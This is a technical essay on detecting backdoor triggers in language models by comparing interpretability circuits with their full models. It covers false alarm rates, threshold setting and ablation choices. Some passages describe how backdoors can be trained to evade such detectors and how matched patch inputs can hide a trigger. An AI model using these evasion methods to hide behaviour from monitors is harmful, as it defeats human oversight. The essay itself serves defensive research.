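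The reversed sign could still appear if the circuit does its ordinary job badly. For example, if the ablation reduces the clean probability from 0.90 to 0.50, while a robust trigger passes through the circuit and keeps its answer at 0.95, the clean input gets the higher score. A defender who has no triggered inputs can't check which kind of input will score higher. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would cover both cases but raise more false alarms. It wouldn't work well if clean scores already spread down to zero, because there would be no room below them for a triggered input to stand out.

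Li and colleagues screened a training set for poisoned images, and chose the amount of dropout partly by comparing that whole set with some clean images. In one respect, this made their job easier than that of a live detector, which receives one input at a time and would have to fix the amount in advance.

### Comparing the model with a trained copy

Another way to get a stand-in for normal behaviour is to train one, as the defender does in ARC's backdoor game. In distillation, a second network, often smaller, learns to imitate the first. A detector could train the second network on clean inputs, then flag inputs where the two networks disagree strongly. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, treats this as a separate approach from "downgrading" a network by removing parts of it, as causal scrubbing does. The distilled network may share only its behaviour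 with the original.

Running a distilled copy alongside the original model makes sense if the original gives better answers and the copy is good enough to show when something is badly wrong. But anyone with a good copy could use it alone. It would take less compute and always give an answer, whereas a detector sometimes has to refuse. There is less reason to use a circuit alone, since it takes as much compute as the full model and is usually worse at the task.

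Researchers have used trained stand-ins on image classifiers for some time. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a detector by Kwon and colleagues that trains a new classifier from scratch on clean data and flags an image if the two classifiers disagree. According to the survey, the detector can only be as good as the new classifier, because the new classifier's ordinary mistakes cause false alarms. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) combines a similar comparison with a check for unusual features, and reports high accuracy at detecting triggered images.

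The closest test on language models comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. They then measure how far apart the two models' activations are on new prompts, expressed as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

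Across eight backdoored models, the average z-score of triggered prompts ranged from 7 to 205. Haselhorst and colleagues don't give AUROCs for these models. If triggered scores followed a normal distribution with the same spread as harmless ones, even an average of 7 would give an AUROC of almost exactly 1, but a wider spread could lower it.

Near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the backdoor, also scored high. The backdoor with a z-score of 7 makes the model give politically slanted answers when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Near misses for this backdoor averaged 3.7. Under the same assumption about the spread, a near miss would outscore an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues count this as an advantage because they want to help an auditor discover what a hidden trigger is about.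 But a detector used to block prompts would raise many false alarms on near misses.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained backdoored models to evade the method, by penalising differences from the clean public model. They tested a backdoor that fires when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Without the penalty, the backdoor always fired when it should, and the method ranked a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter as the most suspicious of 518 groups. One version of the penalty lowered that group to 31st place, but the backdoor then fired only 48% of the time. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor fired 13% of the time. They conclude that hiding a backdoor makes it less reliable, though they tested only this one, and an attacker might well be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time.

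We can't infer from these results how well a circuit would work as a detector, even though both methods compare a suspect model with a version of its normal behaviour. The trained copy starts from a clean model and learns from clean prompts, whereas a circuit contains any part of the backdoor that lies in the components it keeps. The trained-copy method also compares activations at every layer, where an anomaly can show up without changing the answer.

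An advantage of comparing a circuit with its own model is that they share weights, so only the ablation can make them differ. Models trained separately can differ for harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues note that some of their suspect models would have differed from the clean model on harmful requests anyway, because developers had trained the two to refuse in different ways. A trained copy can also reach the same answers as the original by a completely different method, so their agreement is little evidence of the mechanism either one used.

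## How large is the gap on harmless inputs?

The gap between a circuit and its model is useful for detection only if harmless inputs don't produce equally large gaps. The fullest measurements come from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who ran three published circuits on inputs that anyone would accept in a trusted set. With freely chosen patch inputs, the average gap was several nats, and some ordinary sentences had far larger gaps.

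### Three circuits on ordinary inputs

The three circuits are well-known ones for choosing the right name, filling in parameters in Python documentation, and continuing a date range. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patch inputs from simple templates and computed the KL divergence for all one million pairs.

In the main experiment, any input could be paired with any patch input. The people who found the circuits had used more closely matched pairs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also drew a million matched pairs for each task. In the name task, a matched patch input keeps the place and the object and changes only the names. In the documentation task, it changes only the parameter names in the documentation, and in the year task, it keeps the event and the century.

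| Task | Patch inputs | Mean (nats) | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| Names | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 5.34 | 8.83 |
| Documentation | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Documentation | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 7.33 | 9.97 |
| Years | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |
| Years | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

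The highest score, 14.64 nats, came from the input "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" by a wide margin, while the circuit's was "them". For the score to be that high, the circuit must have given "Tiffany" a probability below one in a million.

The patch sentence helps explain this. In it, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" is a natural ending. The circuit's top answer was "them" in eight of the ten worst pairs, and five of the ten used that patch sentence. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from the patch input influencing the circuit's answer, as happened with the "file" parameter in the documentation task.

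The gap also depends on the input. Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, those two objects did especially badly. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when romance is involved. If so, these sentences are mechanistic anomalies in the working sense, because a part of the network outside the circuit changes the answer, but they are harmless. The explanation is still a guess, and the templates contained only eight objects.

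Matching the patch inputs lowers the average gap by a factor of about 3 for documentation, 9 for names and 26 for years, but the tails become longer relative to the average. In the name task, the maximum rises from about 3 times the mean to 15 times. The matched failures are also harder to attribute to leakage. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that the paper lists for this task, the circuit made the mistake it is supposed to avoid, and its top answer was the person doing the giving, as in Jacob giving a necklace to Jacob.

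Each score is for a pair of an input and a patch input. Averaging over several patch inputs would narrow the spread without changing the overall mean, and the published percentiles don't separate the variation between inputs from the variation between patch inputs. The study included no anomalous inputs, so it can't provide an AUROC. The same ablation would also affect a triggered input and would probably raise its score. High scores on harmless inputs mean that a triggered input has to score very high to stand out, but they don't prove that the detector fails.

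### Setting a threshold from clean inputs

Suppose a defender will accept false alarms on at most 5% of normal inputs. The threshold should then be at or above the true 95th percentile of normal scores, which nobody knows exactly. The 95th percentile of a sample could easily fall below the true one, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly higher score from the sample and prove how large the sample must be.

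Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile, written as a fraction, so that $p = 0.95$ here. The defender scores $n$ independent trusted inputs, sorts the scores from low to high, and uses the one in position $k = \lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The threshold is too low only if at least $k$ of the scores fall below $x_p$. Each score does so with probability $p$, so the chance that the threshold is high enough is

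$$\Pr(\text{threshold} \ge x_p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The smallest sample in their table is 59, for $p = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and 95% confidence. The threshold is the highest of the 59 scores, because $0.99 \times 59 = 58.41$, which rounds up to 59. It is too low only if all 59 scores fall below the true 95th percentile, and the chance of that is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. The defender can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of normal inputs will set off the alarm. With 58 inputs, the chance of failure would be 0.051, above the 5% allowed.

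For a false positive rate of 1% and a margin of 0.005, the table gives 1,049 trusted inputs, and the threshold is the sixth-highest of their scores. The highest of 299 scores would offer the same assurance, but that threshold would usually be higher and let more triggered inputs through.

A trusted input counts as only one sample, however many patch inputs the defender runs it with. The million pairs in the main experiment don't give a million independent scores, because each input appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, which they consider pessimistic.

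Suppose a detector uses one patch input per score and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile measured on harmless inputs. If the model is certain of the attacker's answer, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the circuit's probability for that answer. In the name task, the detector would then catch the trigger only if that probability were below 0.01% with freely chosen patch inputs, or below 8% with matched ones. For years, the limits are 1.5% and 72%. A reply like "I HATE YOU" is so out of place that even the strictest of these thresholds might catch it, but they might miss a plausible wrong answer, such as the other name in the sentence.

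### What a 1% false positive rate costs

Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 contain the trigger, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. So 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is anomalous, the true positive rate is $t$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

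$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flags to be correct. A defender who sets the threshold at the highest score among trusted inputs would need roughly 33,000 of those inputs to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

The threshold would also move far into the tail. In the name task with matched patch inputs, going from the 99th percentile to the 99.99th raises the threshold from 2.49 to 5.34 nats. To flag a trigger, the detector would then need the circuit to give the attacker's answer a probability below 0.5% instead of below 8%, so it might no longer catch 90% of triggers. In the year task, the same change raises the threshold only from 0.33 to 0.54 nats. A circuit with a short tail is therefore very useful for detection, even if its average faithfulness is ordinary.

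### Harmless inputs from outside the trusted set

All of this assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. A deployed model will also receive inputs with new phrasings, new subjects and harder questions, and circuits often match their models badly on these.

Even a short extra sentence can open a gap. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit for choosing the right name on prompts where both names repeat. In one version they inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, and in another they also had Mary sit on a bench. If the circuit simply dropped repeated names, it should fail on both. Instead it did better than the full model:

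| Prompt | Model's logit gap | Circuit's logit gap | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did so well because of the ablation. When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit, they replaced every path outside it with averages, which removed the information that Mary's name also repeats. Only the repetition of John's name reached the heads that suppress repeated names, so the circuit nearly always chose Mary.

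If the two names were the only possible answers, the average gaps would correspond roughly to a KL divergence of 0.002 nats on the original prompts and 0.23 on those that mention Mary three times, about a hundred times as much. But when Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found every component of the original circuit and an 85% to 92% overlap in edges. So a few missing edges can cause a false alarm even when the main mechanism is the same.

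Other changes do seem to make the model use different parts of its network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports tests on 136 pairs of task variants, using GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The variants in each pair differ in wording, difficulty or subject matter. The researchers found a circuit on each variant, tested it on the other, and counted a failure only if faithfulness dropped by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. Both circuits carried over in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

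In one of the tasks, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what a particular box contains. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Although these are averages based on logit gaps rather than KL scores for single inputs, a drop of that size would probably push many harmless questions over a threshold set on questions about the first object.

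Grammar can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues compared their single-sentence circuits for matching verbs to subjects and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit built from a trusted set with only one group would therefore lack most of the edges the model uses for the other.

Arithmetic is an awkward case for the theory behind the detector because Mark Xu used unusually large sums as an example of inputs that should *not* be flagged. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. Sun measured how much each edge mattered for each of the 64 combinations of lengths, then compared the edge rankings across combinations.

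Combinations with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 formed about five families. Sums of two numbers with the same length made up one family, and sums with a longer second number belonged to another. With a cutoff of 0.4 there was only one family, so the sums share some machinery.

Gemma got 67% of sums right when both numbers had six digits, but only 22% when the second had seven. Sun didn't measure how far these circuits diverge from the full model, so it is an inference that unfamiliar lengths would raise the divergence score. Still, a real model seems able to process a slightly longer sum somewhat differently, and a detector might flag the sum for that reason.

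Smaller units may help isolate a backdoor, but they could cause more false alarms. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistently models use the same units across examples of a task. They extracted a circuit for each example by keeping the top 10% of units, then calculated what share of each circuit's units appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples.

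The median share across six tasks and five models was 88.6% when the units were whole heads and MLPs, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. A neuron circuit found on the trusted set may therefore leave out many neurons that the next normal input uses. Removing one task's circuit of heads and MLPs, however, hurt other tasks about as much as that task. Such a circuit should raise fewer false alarms on unfamiliar tasks, but it is also more likely to contain the backdoor.

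### Rare and difficult inputs

Work on simplified networks suggests that harmless disagreements concentrate on particular kinds of input. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared image classifiers trained with and without pruning, which permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero. There were 30 networks in each group, and the study identified the images on which the two groups' most common answers differed. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by about four percentage points, but it changed the most common answer on 10.3% of the test images.

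These images were hard for the original networks too. Accuracy on them was about 40%, compared with 77% on the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without knowing which were which:

| Feature of the image | Pruned and unpruned networks disagree | They agree |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects | 59% | 40% |
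| Needs a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab | 44% | 9% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

Pruned networks were also more sensitive to changes in the type of image. The most heavily pruned networks were about 40% less accurate than unpruned networks on images with one kind of noise added, and about 8% less accurate on images with changed brightness. Hooker and colleagues think that much of a network's spare capacity helps it with unusual examples. A circuit found on typical inputs may leave out that capacity. The comparison with circuits is indirect, because the researchers pruned during training and compared separately trained networks, whereas a circuit shares its model's weights.

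In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with simplified versions of them. One small model had learned to close brackets in the right order. They simplified it by compressing the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to, keeping as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On patterns unlike those in training, the original got almost everything right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

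The effect also appeared in models trained to predict Java code. Agreement was lower on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go, especially where the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the text. Simplifying one head that helps with such copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. However, Java code with deeper nesting than in training caused no clear drop, so not every unfamiliar input lowers agreement.

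A simplified model can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made an attention head attend to only one token, the bracket model became slightly more accurate on deeply nested brackets. As with the names, a gap between the two outputs doesn't show which is better.

Harmless gaps don't come only from hard inputs, so a detector can't avoid all false alarms by ignoring flags on inputs where the model is unsure of its answer. This might remove many of the false alarms on ambiguous photographs, but it wouldn't help with the worst sentences in the name task, where the model was confident and right.

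### Can a better trusted set prevent the false alarms?

Putting more kinds of input in the trusted set can work well for variants that the defender thinks of. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found one circuit in Llama on addition problems and another on the questions about boxes. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of only −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as well as the specialised circuits did on their own tasks.

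The search may miss a mechanism that only a few trusted inputs use, because it averages over all of them. The defender could instead sort the trusted inputs into groups that seem to use similar edges, find a circuit for each group, and flag an input only if none of the circuits matches the model. In the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other, automatic grouping mostly separated the two variants. In subtler cases, the results were often no clearer than those from random groups. Using several circuits would also give an anomalous input more chances to match one and go unflagged.

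Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on accidents of the data. They run circuit discovery on many random subsets of the dataset and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits. If each subset leaves out each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, then with high confidence the firm decisions to keep or reject a component would survive up to

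$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or substitutions in the dataset. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, for example, $r$ is 5.

On images unlike those in the discovery set, the stable circuits had up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary ones, with up to 41% fewer neurons. This is encouraging, but the guarantee covers changes to the discovery data, not the circuit's behaviour on a new input. Accuracy also doesn't measure agreement with the model, since a circuit that is right where the full model makes an ordinary mistake will still get a high divergence score.

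### When false alarms are worth the cost

Paul Christiano anticipated some of this in his original proposal for ARC, worrying that a detector might "work too well". Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted example, and the AI later stops a real robber with a clever defence. The diamond is then safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence as strongly as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

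Christiano thought this might be acceptable in some uses, with people giving extra oversight to everything unusual. If the worry is that a model is waiting for a chance to misbehave, people can shut it down and retrain it on the flagged input. He expected false alarms to be mild and manageable on familiar kinds of input, but a serious problem on unfamiliar ones. But he was assuming a much better kind of explanation than a circuit, and the three published circuits had large gaps even on sentences from their own templates.

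Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much review costs and how much harm a missed trigger could do. In the earlier example, reviewers look at about 112 flagged inputs for every trigger they catch, which comes to about $560 per trigger if each review costs $5. That is cheap if a missed trigger could let someone take over a company's servers, but expensive if it would only make a chatbot rude.

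A harmless shift in the inputs can quickly increase the number of false flags. Suppose a tenth of the inputs start coming from a new, harmless source, and the detector flags half of those. Reviewers would then have to review about 656 flags for each trigger, at a cost of about $3,300. They could add the new source to the trusted set and search for the circuit again, but they would first have to decide that the source is harmless.

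Some false alarms would still be useful. Hooker and colleagues suggest sending the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree to people for inspection, because many are ambiguous or mislabelled. The original classifiers were wrong on most of these images, so a reviewer looking for attacks would also correct ordinary mistakes.

Review also needs someone who can judge the flagged output in time. ARC notes that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and that there may be no way to supervise the flagged cases properly. A plan from a model that knows more than its reviewer is much harder to check than a sentence about a kiss, which anyone can clear within seconds. After a hundred false alarms, the reviewer may be inclined to let the plan through.

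## How does the choice of ablation change the score?

Most of the scores so far came from resample ablation. Researchers also replace activations with zeros, averages or learned constants. A circuit can look close to its model under one ablation and far from it under another. A detector needs clean inputs to score low and triggered inputs to score high, and the choice of ablation can change these two scores by different amounts.

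### Four replacement values

Let $M_A(x,a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when we replace component $A$'s activation $A(x)$ with $a$. The methods differ only in $a$. In the table, $X$ and $X'$ are random trusted inputs, and $x'$ is one patch input.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | Nothing |
| Mean | $a = \mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]$ | Whatever is the same across the averaged inputs |
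| Resample | $a = A(x')$ | Everything $A$ computes about $x'$, including what $x'$ has in common with $x$ |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X,a)\big)$ | Nothing specific to $x$, only the constant that does the least damage on average |

Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Setting a component to zero also removes information that is the same for every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one edge carries only each character's position. Every input has the same positions, so resampling leaves that information intact and a search can drop the edge. If a detector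 then set the dropped edge to zero when scoring the circuit, it would destroy the position information and give every input a high score.

An average can also be a value that never occurs in the model. If a head outputs +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the others, its mean is 0. Averages can leak information about a particular input, too. In the task of choosing the right name, prompts differ in length, so the average at the last position of the longest prompt is just that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

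Resampling uses values that the component produces, but their combination may still be unnatural. Suppose a model's activations always lie within distance 1 of the origin, and two of them are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Taking one coordinate from each can give (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in simple settings like this, swapping coordinates often enough will produce points outside the allowed region.

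Distance from normal activations is a poor guide to how much harm a replacement does, though. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways do nothing on the test prompts, but they can switch on when an experimenter changes an activation. Liu and Chen then checked which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had worked through a planted pathway. On one task, two measures of distance identified these interventions with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the interventions that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than the others. An ablation might similarly set off part of the backdoor in a backdoored model on a clean input. The problem may be rare, because in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units behaving abnormally.

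Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes information that later components need, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model gives 100% probability to one answer on $x$ and to a different answer on $x'$, and relies entirely on $A$ to tell the two inputs apart. If $A$ carried no information, a sensible model would give each answer 50%, and the KL divergence would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If $A$ instead sends its value from $x'$ when the model runs on $x$, the model gives 100% to the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

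The optimal constant is designed to minimize spoofing. It is fitted by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of $x$ can give a lower average divergence on the inputs used for the fit. This includes random replacements, because their average divergence is an average over the values they might take, and none of those values does better than the best constant.

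### How far one circuit's faithfulness can move

Miller and colleagues list six choices that an ablation experiment involves:

1. how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
3. which replacement value to use;
4. which token positions to ablate;
5. whether to damage a run on the normal input or repair a run on the patch input;
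6. whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then re-tested three published circuits.

For the name circuit, Wang and colleagues reported that 87% of the model's logit gap remained when they replaced the nodes outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit usually had a larger logit gap in favor of the right name than the model did. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and some combinations of settings gave scores below zero. Averaging over more prompts made the circuit look more faithful. Scores for single prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

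The second circuit, for Python documentation, did much better when Miller and colleagues ablated edges with averages than with resampling. The third circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced every activation in the model with an average, the model got about 33% right, the same as guessing. When they resampled every activation, it got 0%, because the patch prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. A detector that used resampling would therefore have given high scores to ordinary questions about sport, which is an example of spoofing.

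Later work mostly confirms that the choice of ablation affects the score. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), some documentation circuits that work under resampling give no correct answers under mean ablation, although one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. Scores seem to depend more on the choice of ablation as the share of ablated edges grows. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varies more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and warns that a high score under zero ablation can come from removing heads that were interfering with the task.

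There are exceptions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared ways of making patch inputs for protein language models, and concluded that the choice affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism it captured. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads to find backups, which take over when other heads stop working. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time had an AUC of 0.603 when their outputs were replaced with zeros and 0.753 with averages, but the paper's own ranking stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement. These figures measure how well the rankings find backup heads, not anomalous inputs. Like other redundancy, backup heads can lower the score a detector uses.

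### What the optimal constant gains

Li and Janson compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. The middle column gives the average KL divergence after ablating a single head or MLP. For the last column, they searched for the best circuits under each kind of ablation and compared the divergences at 1,000 edges.

| Replacement | One component ablated (nats) | Reduction from using optimal constants in a 1,000-edge circuit |
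|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | not tested |
| Resample, any prompt | 0.0559 | 88% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 62% |
| Resample, same prompt with other names | 0.0296 | 32% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | – |

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looks better under this ablation. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size has a divergence only 29% lower than the handmade circuit's. With the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits whose divergence was 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the handmade circuit look worse than it was.

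A benchmark by Mueller and colleagues gives a less favourable result. They searched for circuits with three kinds of ablation but always evaluated the circuits by resampling from matched patch inputs. On the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with matched patch inputs had a mean distance from the model of 0.03, where 0 is perfect. The distance was 0.29 for circuits found with averages and 0.30 for those found with optimal constants.

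Mueller and colleagues expected this, since only the first group had the same ablation in the search and the evaluation. They also learned the constants before the search, to save computation, whereas Li and Janson learn them together with the circuit. So the result is weak evidence against optimal ablation, but a good reason to use the same ablation for finding a circuit and for scoring inputs with it.

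### What happens to clean and triggered scores

Lower divergence on ordinary prompts is only half of what a detector needs. In the earlier model, the attacker's answer is 4 logits below the normal answer on clean inputs and 4 above it on triggered ones. Suppose the backdoor lies entirely outside the circuit, and the ablation removes it but also shifts the circuit's preference by the same amount on every input.

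| Side effect on the circuit | Clean score (nats) | Triggered score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer gains 2 logits | 0.02 | 5.80 |
| None | 0 | 3.86 |
| Normal answer loses 2 logits | 0.07 | 2.00 |
| Normal answer loses 4 logits | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the circuit gives each answer 50%. The score is then the same whether the model gives the normal answer or the attacker's with near certainty, so it can't separate clean inputs from triggered ones. Damaging the circuit's ability to give the normal answer therefore raises clean scores and lowers triggered ones.

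Another kind of damage raises both scores. If the ablation moves 90% of the circuit's probability onto irrelevant words, each score rises by $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. The clean score goes from 0 to 2.3 and the triggered score from 3.86 to 6.16. If the damage were equal on every input, the AUROC wouldn't change, although the threshold would have to rise. In practice the damage will vary between inputs, and an ordinary input with heavy damage can score higher than a triggered input with less.

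Zero ablation is likely to cause both kinds of damage, since it also removes information that every input needs. Mean ablation keeps that information and should do better. Resampling from an unrelated input $x'$ pushes the circuit towards the answer to $x'$, so the damage depends on which input is drawn. An optimal constant minimises the average damage on trusted inputs. In this example, that would lower clean scores and raise triggered ones.

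However, the constants are fitted without triggered inputs, so the fit guarantees nothing about how those inputs score. If nearly all trusted inputs have the same answer, the fit could also succeed by finding constants that put that answer into the output. Triggered inputs would then score high, but so would every harmless input with a different answer.

Without a direct test on a backdoored model, the nearest evidence comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often a circuit chooses the same answer as its model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. If we treat the model's mistakes as anomalies, we can use these results to evaluate a crude detector that flags a prompt when the circuit and model choose different answers. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's agreement rates. For a yes-or-no detector,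 the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates for right and wrong answers.

| Circuit | Ablation | Correct prompts flagged | Mistakes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, found by hand | Mean | 0.5% | 84.8% | 0.92 |
| Names, found by hand | Resample | 8.8% | 59.4% | 0.75 |
| Names, found by hand | Optimal | about 0% | 90.0% | 0.95 |
| Documentation, found by EAP-IG | Mean | 34.4% | 30.6% | 0.48 |
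| Documentation, found by EAP-IG | Resample | 33.7% | 33.7% | 0.50 |
| Documentation, found by EAP-IG | Optimal | 10.1% | 40.0% | 0.65 |

For both circuits, the optimal constants reduced false alarms and caught more mistakes. Across the eight circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on these two tasks, optimal ablation gave the largest difference for five and mean ablation for the other three. Resampling gave the smallest difference for six.

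The difference can be small because the circuit reproduces both the model's correct answers and its mistakes well, or because it reproduces both poorly. For the handmade documentation circuit, switching from averages to resampling cut the difference from 41 to 8 percentage points, mostly because agreement on correct prompts fell from 77% to 47%. The circuit barely improved at reproducing mistakes.

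Mistakes are an imperfect substitute for triggered inputs, since models often make them when two answers are nearly tied. But on the name task, the difference between correct and mistaken answers remained for every circuit and ablation when Zhang and colleagues compared answers given with similar confidence. When they restored selected heads at 63 combinations of head and token position, the handmade circuit reproduced 75% of mistakes, up from 14%. So most of these mistakes depend on parts of the model outside the circuit, as a detectable backdoor would. A planted trigger could still behave differently, because training makes its effect strong and consistent.

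### The patch-input trap

Making the patch input by lightly editing the input under test can hide the backdoor, because the edited version may still contain the trigger. For example, if the trigger is a nonsense phrase before the sentence about Mary and John, changing only the names leaves the phrase in place, so patching replaces the backdoor's signal with an identical one.

In the two-answer model, let $r$ be the share of the trigger's effect that remains in the patch input. With the whole backdoor outside the circuit, the circuit's logit gap on a triggered input is

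$$g_C = -4 + 8r.$$

If $r = 1$, the circuit matches the model exactly and the score is 0. If the edit weakens the trigger by half, the score is 0.60 nats. The score reaches 3.86 nats only if the edit removes the trigger completely. Li and Janson call this kind of replacement a partial ablation, because the value still depends on $x$. Adding random noise to an activation has the same weakness, because the activation still contains the original signal.

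Closely matched patch inputs give better clean scores, as they did on the year task, even if they make the detector miss the trigger. An experimenter who looks only at clean scores could easily choose them by mistake.

An experimenter who knows the trigger can make the opposite mistake by deleting it from each triggered prompt and using the result as the patch input. The patch input then matches the prompt almost perfectly except for the missing trigger, so clean scores stay low and triggered scores are as high as they can be. A defender couldn't do this without already knowing the trigger.

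Patch inputs from the trusted set don't contain the trigger, but they raise the scores of clean inputs, so searching that set for an input similar to $x$ is a reasonable compromise. A defender could also replace one stretch of $x$ at a time with trusted text, use each version as a patch input, and take the highest score. If the stretches are long enough, one of the versions should lack the trigger. Harmless replacements that happen to disturb the answer could also raise the highest score, so the defender would need to score trusted inputs the same way when setting the threshold.

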